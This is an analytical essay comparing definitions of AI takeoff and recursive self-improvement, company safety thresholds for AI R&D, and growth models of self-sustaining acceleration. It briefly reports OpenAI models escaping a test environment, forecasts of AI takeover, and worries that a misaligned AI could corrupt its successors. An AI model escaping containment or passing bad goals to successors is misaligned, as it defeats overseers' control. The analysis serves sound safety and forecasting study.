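In the remaining definition, takeoff begins when recursive self-improvement does. Kahn (2025) wrote in *Past the event horizon?*, a Fortune article, that the term refers to "the moment AI begins to self-improve". Kahn was explaining *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), announced that "the takeoff has started". Altman cited scientists who said AI had made them two or three times as productive, and the use of existing AI tools to build better systems. He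 called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and acknowledged that it was different from an AI rewriting its own code with no help. The usage is still current. The introduction to Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) describes the widespread belief that AI will have a "fast takeoff" as it gets better at improving itself.

This definition has the advantage of specifying a cause, self-improvement. If people did all the research, AI could still reach human level (Bostrom's threshold), automate every cognitive task (Davidson's) or double world output in a year (Christiano's) without ever improving itself. Starting takeoff at self-improvement excludes that case.

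The disadvantage is that nobody can say exactly when self-improvement begins. Eric Drexler, who expects advanced AI to consist of many specialised services, describes a continuum from the whole world working to improve a system to the system improving itself with almost no outside help. Real projects lie somewhere between. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for systems that can build their own successors entirely, and by that standard Altman's announcement was premature. The loosest standard would count any help from AI, so takeoff would have begun when AI engineers started using code written by chatbots.

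Outsiders also have trouble seeing what is happening. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) argues that a crude form of recursive self-improvement is already under way, but notes that METR's report on Anthropic omits many important figures because the company did not let METR share them. People may also see no sign of the change in their daily lives. In July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment, Fortune (2026) contrasted two views of the singularity, the point at which AI transforms civilisation. The futurist Ray Kurzweil imagines an unmistakable break, while Altman thinks the change begins when people are still in control and life seems normal. If Altman is right, people may still disagree years later about when it began.

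A forecaster can make the start of takeoff less ambiguous by naming a threshold, such as the month when AI contributes more than people do to the next model. The AI Futures Model instead starts from AI's ability to automate coding. Self-improvement also has no natural endpoint, so people usually use Bostrom's concept of superintelligence as the end.

### One invented history, five answers

Suppose events go as follows.

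- **January 2028:** At four leading companies, AI systems start to contribute more than people do to improving the next model.
- **July 2029:** AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks.
- **January 2032:** An AI system matches human professionals at virtually every cognitive task.
- **July 2032:** There are enough chips for AI to take over all of those tasks.
- **January 2033:** AI reaches strong superintelligence.

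The four companies stay within three months of one another throughout. World output grows by 4% in 2031, 6% in 2032, 10% in 2033 and 20% in 2034, then doubles in 2035.

| Definition | Start | End | Length | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | January 2032 | January 2033 | One year | Moderate |
| Yudkowsky and Hanson | Never, since no project pulls away | None | None | Not a hard takeoff |
| Christiano | January 2035, when the first one-year doubling begins | January 2036 | One year | Fast |
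| Davidson | July 2029 | July 2032 | Three years | None, only a number |
| Onset of self-improvement | January 2028 | January 2033, if superintelligence is the end line | Five years | None, only a number |

In the four years before 2035, output grows by 4%, 6%, 10% and 20%, which compounds to about 46%. Because output does not double in that time, the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition. It is moderate by Bostrom's definition and not hard by Yudkowsky's.

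People using different definitions can also disagree about whether takeoff has already happened, even if they agree on every fact in the list. In January 2034, someone using Bostrom's or Davidson's definition would say that takeoff was over. Someone using Christiano's would say that the explosive part had not begun, and someone using Yudkowsky's would say that there had been no hard takeoff.

The five-year length in the last row depends on what counts as the start of self-improvement. If people still do a small but necessary part of the research until January 2031, self-improvement starts then under Anthropic's stricter standard, and the length is two years.

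### Speed, continuity and concentration

Much of the confusion arises because people use "fast" and "slow" to describe several different properties of a takeoff. Speed is how long the transition takes between two stated thresholds. Continuity is whether progress follows the earlier trend or jumps above it. Concentration is how much of the transition happens inside one project. It also matters whether a claim is about what AI systems can do or how they have changed the world.

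Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a score has been rising 10 points a year and a new system adds 50 at once, the jump is worth five years. A takeoff can be very fast without any such jump. In the handover history, each tripling of efficiency followed smoothly from the last, but the change would hardly have seemed gradual to the people living through it.

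Calling a takeoff continuous also requires choosing which trend it continues. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster in 1800 who extended the previous hundred years would have been surprised by the next hundred, though one who knew about earlier accelerations might not have been.

A takeoff can be smooth and short but still decades away. In a comment on the forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, one reader supposes that the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10^33 arithmetic operations to train and superintelligence takes 10^34. The two might arrive a year apart, with no jump between them, because superintelligence needs only about three times as much compute. But developers might need decades to reach either figure. Somebody in 2000 who predicted a smooth, one-year takeoff before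 2029 would have had long timelines and a short takeoff.

A very fast takeoff makes a single winner more likely, which is one reason Bostrom and Yudkowsky often seem to be describing the same event. A company with a three-month lead finishes a three-day takeoff before its rivals start, but in a ten-year takeoff, a company with the same lead stays only three months ahead. Speed alone doesn't determine whether there is a single winner, though. A government that controlled the supply of chips could pull ahead over ten years, and Hanson's economy could double every few months with thousands of firms sharing the growth.

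### Why a "slow" takeoff can come sooner

Christiano used "slow" takeoff to mean that AI would already have transformed the world before superintelligence arrived. He argued that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI should be easier to build than the AI itself and should have nearly as much effect. If so, people would live through several years of large changes before superintelligence.

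A change to the invented history illustrates this. Suppose the AI milestones stay on the same dates but businesses adopt AI sooner, so that output grows by 10%, 20%, 25% and 30% in the four years from 2031 and then doubles in 2035 as before. The takeoff is now slow, because output has grown 2.1-fold by the end of 2034. But output is higher than in the "fast" version at the end of every year from 2031 on, and about 47% higher by January 2035. A worker in the slow version would face more disruption, and face it earlier.

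Early use of AI may also bring the later milestones forward. In a smooth takeoff, AI helps produce more AI from an early stage, while in a sharp one developers make little serious use of it in their own work until near the end. A smooth takeoff could therefore well be faster in calendar time, according to the forum post.

Yudkowsky thought Christiano's framing was misleading because it compares the two scenarios by how long before superintelligence AI's large effects begin, and the date of superintelligence is not fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff have usually also expected superintelligence later, which puts the large effects further from today too. Yudkowsky is right that a slow takeoff does not by itself imply that large effects come sooner. They come sooner if superintelligence arrives on the same date in both scenarios, or if early feedback brings that date forward enough.

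Yudkowsky also rejected the claim that a slightly worse AI has nearly as much effect as a slightly better one. He argued that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery humans have, yet they have not got even a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers do select AI systems for it. AI models older than today's best have been useful enough to sell, which favours Christiano. But they have not transformed the economy, so the large effects he expected before superintelligence have yet to appear.

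Christiano's forecasts show that "slow" does not mean "far away". According to Mowshowitz, Christiano predicted in November 2026 that AI would progress very rapidly very soon and might take over within six to twelve months. If AI advanced that quickly and world output then doubled within a year or so, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own test, because output has not come close to doubling in the past four years.

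The forum post recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Several readers replied that no pair of adjectives is informative enough, and that it is better to name the start and end and give the months or years between them. One of them cares most about the period between senior officials realising what is coming and AI systems becoming able to take over the world. That period is hard to date, but governments could still act during it.

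### Whether impact will lag capability

In the invented history, AI reaches strong superintelligence two years before explosive economic growth begins. Some researchers expect a much longer gap. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast society transforms more than the pace of AI progress will. They take recursive self-improvement seriously and plan to test for it, so their position is mainly about impact takeoff and allows for a rapid capability takeoff.

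Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but each new drug then has to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. The researchers ask whether this delay could be shortened by replacing some testing with computer simulations or by changing how regulators work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that where safety is critical, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

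Davidson also expects a lag, though a shorter one, because firms are slow to reorganise, workers resist replacement, and people will be reluctant to hand important decisions to machines. Davidson's median estimate for the capability takeoff is about three years, but if people keep AI under control, it might take around ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%.

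The main reply is that AI could also speed up physical technology. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) proposes measuring takeoff by progress in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Cotra asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On a typical fast-takeoff view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology barely changes, then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months, weeks or days. On what Cotra calls a slow view, AI has to automate factories and chip production before the feedback becomes strong, but the world is still unrecognisable within a few years. Many sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly, or merely to keep up its present pace.

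Altman describes one way physical production could accelerate. People might have to build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, but those robots could then mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, chips and data centres.

How much AI could speed up the development of physical technology depends on how much of the work is thinking. If thinking takes half the time needed to develop a new battery, making it instant would only double the speed of development, but if it takes 90%, development would be ten times as fast. To speed it up further, AI would have to shorten the other work, by designing experiments that need fewer attempts or by building laboratories and factories more quickly. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years would still take five years unless doctors found an earlier sign that the drug worked.

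The historical evidence for long lags is good, but it comes from technologies that could not help remove their own bottlenecks, such as electricity, which factories were slow to redesign themselves around. If AI is merely very useful, and people deploy it through ordinary companies under ordinary regulation, the lag that Kapoor and colleagues describe seems likely. The case for a long lag is much weaker if AI can run a supply chain or persuade a regulator, and weaker still if it acts without regulators' approval.

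Yudkowsky accepts much of the argument about bottlenecks but draws a more alarming conclusion from it. If designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference because approval takes months, then AI can improve enormously with little visible effect on GDP. Companies could widen this gap between capability and economic effect by using their best models for their own research instead of selling them. A government that relies on economic statistics to detect takeoff may therefore notice it only after the capability takeoff is over.

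## Recursive self-improvement: what counts and what does not

Much of the disagreement over whether takeoff has started comes from different definitions of recursive self-improvement. The broadest definition in current use already applied in 2016, when researchers used AI to find better ways to train neural networks.

### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

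In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that Good left a step implicit, since the better machine must then design one better than itself, and so on. Good gives a reason to expect the first improvement, but none to expect the later ones to be large. If the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and the gain keeps halving, no machine will ever be more than about 21% better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues make the objection more generally, arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or the process runs short of something else it needs.

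Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised, and may have coined, the term "recursive self-improvement" in his 2001 writing on "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite its own design. Good's machine surpasses people at everything, whereas a seed AI would only have to be good enough at AI design to make itself better at it.

People have improved their tools and scientific methods for thousands of years, but the human brain has hardly changed. An AI that rewrites its own design also changes the system doing the improving. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that this loop would either die out, because each improvement led to too few others, or speed up sharply. Progress would stay steady only if improvements got harder to find at just the right rate to cancel out the AI's growing ability. The argument is most convincing for a program that needs only its own code. An AI company also needs chips, electricity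 and time to run experiments, and shortages of these could hold progress to a moderate pace for years.

Today's systems fit Good's picture better than Yudkowsky's. A language model's skills are stored as billions of numbers rather than readable source code, but the model can help a company train a new one. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer accordingly defines recursive self-improvement as one AI system creating a better one, which then creates an even better one.

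### Three ways of using the term now

Ord applies the term to any AI contribution to AI R&D, whether people still do almost all of the work or none of it. The AI may edit its own files or build a new system, and the gains may grow explosively, multiply the pace of progress by a fixed amount, or soon taper off. His examples of early contributions include the 2016 training work, a 2022 system that found faster ways to multiply matrices, and models that write code for new models.

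Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, defines recursive self-improvement as requiring an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and acknowledges that the company had not reached that point. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the term to early signs, reported by Anthropic, that AI was speeding up AI research. Clark told Axios then that there was a better than 60% chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028. Under his stricter definition, he was forecasting recursive self-improvement, but Axios's readers would have gathered that it had already started.

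OpenAI also uses the term loosely in places. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, includes the goal of finding "ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". A loop in which people still do some of the work isn't recursive self-improvement by Anthropic's definition.

Cunningham and colleagues mostly avoid the term "recursive self-improvement". They note that if it covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, it could apply to almost every technology in history. They use four terms instead. A feedback loop exists when a system's output today becomes its input tomorrow. R&D automatability means that AI alone can make improvements as good as human researchers' at equal cost. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI can keep progress speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. An intelligence explosion,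 in their sense, means that capabilities become infinite in a finite time.

Ord's definition suits a mathematical study of everything the feedback might do, but it is useless as a warning because it has already been met for a decade. Anthropic's definition describes a more definite event, though a company could speed up enormously without that event ever happening. Using four separate terms is clumsier, but it makes it much harder to assume that one development leads to the next.

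### A ladder with five rungs

The conditions people have in mind when they use the term form a rough ladder:

1. Assistance: AI does some useful part of AI R&D.
2. Speed-up: progress is faster than the same people could manage with the same chips and no help from AI.
3. Automatability: AI could do all AI R&D as well as people, at a competitive cost.
4. Automation: AI actually does all of it.
5. Self-sustaining acceleration: progress keeps getting faster even if staff, chips and other outside inputs stop growing.

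Under Ord's definition, AI assistance is enough to count as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's definition, from Favaro and Clark, is harder to classify because it describes what a system is capable of (automatability), but Cunningham and colleagues read it as meaning full automation.

AI can help with research without speeding it up. Agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) run on chips that researchers could have used for experiments, and people have to check their work. If a team saves ten hours a week on writing code but spends ten more reviewing it, it has saved no time overall. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew.

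A company can also move several times faster with AI that could not run the research alone. In an experiment Favaro and Clark describe, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

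Agents have done much worse without a score to optimize. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study from last summer in which agents received the research questions behind unpublished conference papers, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could set up experiments, but they kept following approaches that had obviously failed. This is good evidence that those models fell short of automatability, but weaker evidence about speed-up, since researchers can abandon a bad idea themselves and have the agents test the next one.

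Research that could be automated may not be, because regulation or slow adoption could keep people in their jobs, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Definitions of "automatable" also set different cost limits. If an AI system could do all of a company's research at three times the cost of its staff, that research would count as automatable within the fivefold limit in Anthropic's safety policy, but not by the equal-cost standard of Cunningham and colleagues. Even if a company did automate all its research, progress would slow if the remaining ideas got harder to find faster than the AI got better at finding them.

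These stages do not have to come in order. Self-sustaining acceleration requires human labour to stop growing, but not to disappear, so a company with a fixed staff of 500 could reach it while those 500 people still made decisions no AI could make. Another company might automate too early, with AI that did worse research than the people it replaced. Self-sustaining acceleration also does not guarantee infinite capability in finite time. Ord shows that growth can outpace every exponential and still stay finite at every date.

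### Five hard cases

| Case | Assistance | Speed-up | Automatability | Automation | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips designed with older chips | No | No | No | No | No |
| A model trained on its own outputs | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| A faster training kernel found by AI | Yes | Slight | No | No | No |
| Agents that write most of a lab's code | Yes | Probably | Not shown | No | Not shown |
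| A fully automated lab whose progress slows | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes | Yes | No |

Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. This feedback loop doesn't meet even Ord's definition, because no AI needs to take part. It also hasn't led to runaway progress. Cunningham and colleagues count semiconductors among the industries where steady progress has required ever more research effort. The loop counts as assistance once AI helps to design chips for AI, as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has done. In AlphaEvolve, Gemini language models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes.

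Training a model on its own outputs falls short of the strict definition of recursive self-improvement, though it sounds closer than anything else in the table. A model might write ten solutions to each of a million maths problems, after which a checking program discards the wrong ones and the company trains the model on the rest. The model often gets better, but it does not choose the problems or the training method, and much of the gain comes from the checker. Without a checker, mistakes go back into the training data, and repeated rounds tend to make the outputs worse and more alike. Salvaggio compares such a closed loop to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. Pickering (2026), in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, argues that AI is only assisting as long as people choose the objectives and vet the data. That is fair by the strict definition, but AI that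 only assists can still make progress much faster.

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a chip. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the system had shortened the training of its own successor. But for progress to keep accelerating, each slightly better Gemini would have to find bigger speedups than the last, and the chip limits how fast any kernel can run.

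The fourth case describes Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. A lab could reach 100% and still rely on people to decide which experiments to run. Anthropic tested how well models make that kind of decision, using moments from real research sessions. A separate Claude judged whether a model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. The best model won 64% of the time when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, but the models won only about 20% of the time when the researcher's choice was strong.

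OpenAI's automated research intern is similar. According to Fortune (2026), the company said in September that it had built one by its own metrics, and defined it as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction". A system can meet that definition by providing only assistance. The automated researcher planned for March 2028 would set its own research questions with less human supervision. How close it comes to automatability depends on how much supervision remains.

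In the last case, a company that has been tripling its algorithmic efficiency every year hands all its research to AI, with no new chips. The AI systems first double efficiency in three months, but each later doubling takes 50% longer than the one before, so the second takes four and a half months and the third just under seven. After about fourteen months, efficiency has grown eightfold, compared with less than fourfold at the old pace. The next doubling takes ten months, which is slower than the seven and a half it would have taken at the old pace. The company fully meets both Ord's definition and Anthropic's, even though there is no explosion. A regulator who watched only for runaway progress would miss more than a year of unusually fast research done entirely by AI.

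### What the "self" is

When Claude helps to train a new Claude, the old model does not change. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to, and suggests that where people draw the boundary of a system affects what they conclude it can do.

Whether an AI system counts as improving itself depends on what the "self" includes. If it includes only one model's trained weights, building a successor is not self-improvement. If it includes a family of models, Claude improves itself whenever it helps build the next Claude, but not when a rival company uses it to do identical work on a different model. If it includes the whole company, with its staff and chips, any firm that reinvests its profits improves itself.

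The pace of progress depends mainly on whether the new system is better than the old one at making further improvements, and little on where these boundaries are drawn. If an AI builds a successor that is more pleasant to talk to but no better at research, the successor does not speed up later improvements, even if the two models share a name.

The boundary matters more when somebody claims that a loop runs without people. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper arguing that any such loop relies on the assumption that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". That signal is the checker for the maths problems and a set of automatic tests for AlphaEvolve. In Anthropic's supervision experiment, it was a scoring rule that people wrote. If the agents could not make progress on the next problem until somebody wrote a new rule for it, that person is part of the system that is improving.

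The term "self-improvement" also obscures a safety problem, because a successor may not have the same goals as the system that built it. Ord warns that a single AI with bad goals could deliberately corrupt all later ones. Favaro and Clark worry that, even without deliberate corruption, today's rare misbehaviour could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand.

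### What the company thresholds detect

Three leading companies have written thresholds for AI R&D into their safety policies. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in July 2026, and the company still listed it as current in December. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. The company was still applying it in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The entries for Google DeepMind paraphrase the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

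| Threshold | Wording | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", with costs "within a factor of 5" | Automatability |
| Anthropic, acceleration | "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", plausibly "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering" | Twofold speed-up |
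| OpenAI, High | Impact "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Strong assistance |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | Roughly automatability |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | "a generational model improvement" in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", "sustainably for several months" | Fivefold speed-up |
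| Google DeepMind, acceleration | People have used AI to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Speed-up |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | Automatability |

Anthropic measures the doubling against a pace that lasted at least three generations of models. Its policy also requires it to be plausible that the trend, if it continues, "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration". This is the closest wording in the table to self-sustaining acceleration, but applying it requires a judgement about the future, and it doesn't exclude help from new chips. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company could determine in November that it had met the threshold partly on the basis of what it expected from future models, because expecting a doubling is enough.

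OpenAI's High level concerns how much help each researcher gets compared with 2024. A lab short of chips could give everyone an excellent assistant and still barely speed up. The framework requires only security controls at the High level, but at the Critical level OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The OpenAI framework describes a Critical model as "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)", but neither indicator tests for full automation. Human researchers with very good AI tools might reach the fivefold pace. A lab with no human researchers that ran at three times the 2024 pace would fall short of it, though its AI might well qualify as a superhuman research scientist. In OpenAI's example, a step like the one from its model o1 to its successor o3 would take four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. If that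 step took ten weeks, progress would be twice as fast as in 2024 but still far short of the fivefold threshold.

The indicators are also hard to check. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* says that the framework never defines a generational improvement or "several months". The post also notes that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked risk that no outside group had evaluated.

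None of the three companies has a threshold that depends on AI doing all the research. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a Chinese newspaper column, proposes rules that come closer to one. Ordinary research assistance would face no extra limits, a lab where AI did most of the R&D would need a special licence and continuous audits, and unsupervised development of full recursive self-improvement would in principle be forbidden. The automated lab whose progress is slowing would face the toughest of these rules. A company whose staff used AI to work five times as fast might face much lighter ones, so a regulator who cares about both cases would also need a test for the pace of research.

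Self-sustaining acceleration is even harder to write into a rule. To observe it, a company would have to stop adding staff and chips and see whether progress kept speeding up, and a company competing with rivals is unlikely to try that. Researchers instead have to estimate how strongly each part of the loop affects the next, then calculate what would happen if the outside inputs stopped growing.

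## When the feedback loop sustains its own acceleration

Researchers who calculate whether AI progress could keep speeding up by itself usually start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It describes how research raises productivity. Applied to AI, it gives the speed at which algorithmic efficiency (*A*) improves:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- **dA/dt** is the amount by which efficiency rises per unit of time.
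- ***L*** is the amount of research labour.
- **δ** is the productivity of a single researcher, and only sets the overall scale.
- **λ** describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- **β** describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same team improves efficiency at half the former percentage rate once efficiency has quadrupled.

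Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). With a fixed number of human researchers, this rate falls as *A* rises, so the workforce has to keep growing to keep the rate constant.

### Replacing human labour with AI labour

A company can expand an AI workforce without buying chips, because better methods let the same chips do more work. Suppose AI does all the research, on an amount of compute *C*. If doubling *A* lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, then L = C · A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

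dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by *A* again gives a growth rate of δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). With *C* fixed, growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Each gain in efficiency adds researchers, which speeds up progress, and uses up some of the easier ideas, which slows it down. The condition says that the extra researchers have to help more than the harder ideas hurt.

The step L = C · A is simple if *A* measures how efficiently a model runs. But algorithmic efficiency refers to training, and better training produces smarter AI researchers, not more of them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) treats a doubling of training efficiency as equivalent to a doubling of the workforce, but describes that assumption as potentially questionable. Ord points out that a model built on efficiency alone describes an explosion of labour,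 not of intelligence. Such a model may understate what could happen, since AI researchers could also work on making themselves smarter.

The letter *r* means different things in different papers. In Ord's paper it is the exponent 1 + λ − β. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in an influential 2025 analysis of the same question, use it for the ratio λ/β, as do Chan and colleagues, a group that includes both of them. Growth accelerates when *r* is above 1 under either definition, but the values of *r* generally differ.

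Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so it multiplies the time until the next doubling by 2^(β−λ). Two cases illustrate this, and in both the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* as 1 + λ − β | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| *r* as λ/β | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Each doubling, compared with the one before | About 7% shorter | About 15% longer |
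| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 21 months |
| Time for all ten | 3.7 years | 10 years |

At a steady pace, ten doublings would take five years. The AI researchers are equally good in both cases, which differ only in how fast ideas get harder to find.

### Why a one-off speed-up fades

A tool that makes researchers more productive does not by itself produce lasting acceleration. Suppose people still run the research, λ is 0.6, β is 0.5, and the workforce grows 2.5-fold a year, just enough to keep efficiency tripling every year. Then every researcher gets an AI assistant that doubles their output but never improves.

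The growth rate of efficiency immediately rises by 52%. But the researchers now reach the harder problems sooner, so after a year the growth rate is only 24% above its old level. After two years the difference is 13%, and after three it is 7%. Eventually efficiency grows at its old rate again, with the company about nine months ahead of where it would have been.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a general rule that the growth rate rises when λ times the growth of research effort exceeds β times the growth of efficiency. To hold the pace at 52% above normal in this example, the assistant's effect would have to grow by about 60% a year, from doubling output to tripling it and then to multiplying it by five. Speeding progress up further would require even faster growth. When AI does all the research, effort grows as fast as efficiency, so the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β.

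When a company reports that its staff are twice as productive, we therefore also need to know how quickly that figure is rising compared with how quickly the research is getting harder.

### The 15% threshold

People and AI currently share the work, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition, stated in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. In Jones's equation, λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to labour. When one thing affects another through a chain of steps, the elasticities along the chain multiply.

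The chain here has three links, and progress accelerates by itself if their product is greater than 1.

- **The return to research** is how much efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Over a period of steady growth, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling every year, which makes it 1.
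- **The response of capability to efficiency** comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, tripling training compute has gone with about seven more points, which corresponds to a value of 6.5. The calculation assumes that better algorithms raise the score as much as extra compute does.
- **The response of research effort to capability** is how much more research gets done when models improve by one ECI point. There is almost no direct evidence on it.

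The first two numbers determine how large the third has to be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so for the acceleration to sustain itself, a model that scores one point higher must raise AI R&D productivity by about 15%. Gaining a point takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency, and with a return to research of 1, that makes further progress about 15% harder. A smaller productivity boost would not make up for the added difficulty. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

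Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual boost. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold speed-up. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%.

Even 9% is probably too high. The fourfold figure is staff's own estimate of their productivity gain, and research also depends on experiments, which do not run four times as fast just because the code was written faster. Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer who draws on the same model, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. With a threshold of 15%, that implies a current boost of only 1.5% to 3% a point. Over 16 points, that gives a total research speed-up of roughly 1.3 to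 1.6 times, which is low but not absurd.

The threshold is no more certain. Epoch AI's best guess, once later stages of training are included, is that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. In that case, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to around 7%, so the 9% estimate would exceed it. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold, and those inputs may well have grown faster than the calculation assumes, given the surge in OpenAI's internal use of coding models.

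The 9% is also an average over a period in which models went from being little help to writing most of the code. Cunningham and colleagues think the boost per point is rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A recent value could therefore be above 15% even if the average is 9%. Their conclusion that the loop was not yet self-sustaining is reasonable given the limited data, but we can infer little from it about 2027.

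We can also infer little from it about a company that has automated everything. In that case AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency, so the last two links multiply to 1 and only the return to research matters. Cunningham and colleagues set that return to 1, so with their inputs a fully automated lab with no other bottleneck would be exactly at the threshold.

### Acceleration that never reaches infinity

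In the first worked case, each doubling takes 7% less time than the last. Infinitely many of these doublings would take about seven and a half years in total, at which point the equation puts *A* at infinity, which mathematicians call a singularity. Nobody who works on these models seems to expect this to happen literally, and Ord treats it as a sign that the equation must stop describing reality before that date.

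Ord's main result is that faster-than-exponential growth need not end in a singularity. Economists tend to miss this because they usually assume that progress depends on *A* raised to some power, and in such equations faster-than-exponential growth always ends in a singularity. Under the slightly different equation dA/dt = A · log(A), log(A) grows exponentially, so *A* eventually outpaces every ordinary exponential but is still finite on every date. This equation could apply if each AI researcher became a little more productive as the total number of them grew.

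The larger gap appears when the model includes the time each cycle takes. An AI has to design, test and train its successor before the successor can start work, so improvement comes in steps rather than continuously. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He proves that a singularity requires capability to grow without limit and generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period.

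A company that needs three months for every cycle can never meet the second requirement, however large each improvement is. Suppose its first cycle doubles efficiency, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by 8, and so on. Efficiency rises 1,024-fold after one year and about 69-billion-fold after two. This is far faster than exponential growth, but efficiency remains finite at every date.

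The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the opposite case in 1985. If AI did the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computer speed would halve the time needed for the next one. Doublings that took two years, then one, then six months, and so on, would all be finished within four years. For that to happen, AI would have to design and manufacture new chips in days, then minutes, then less.

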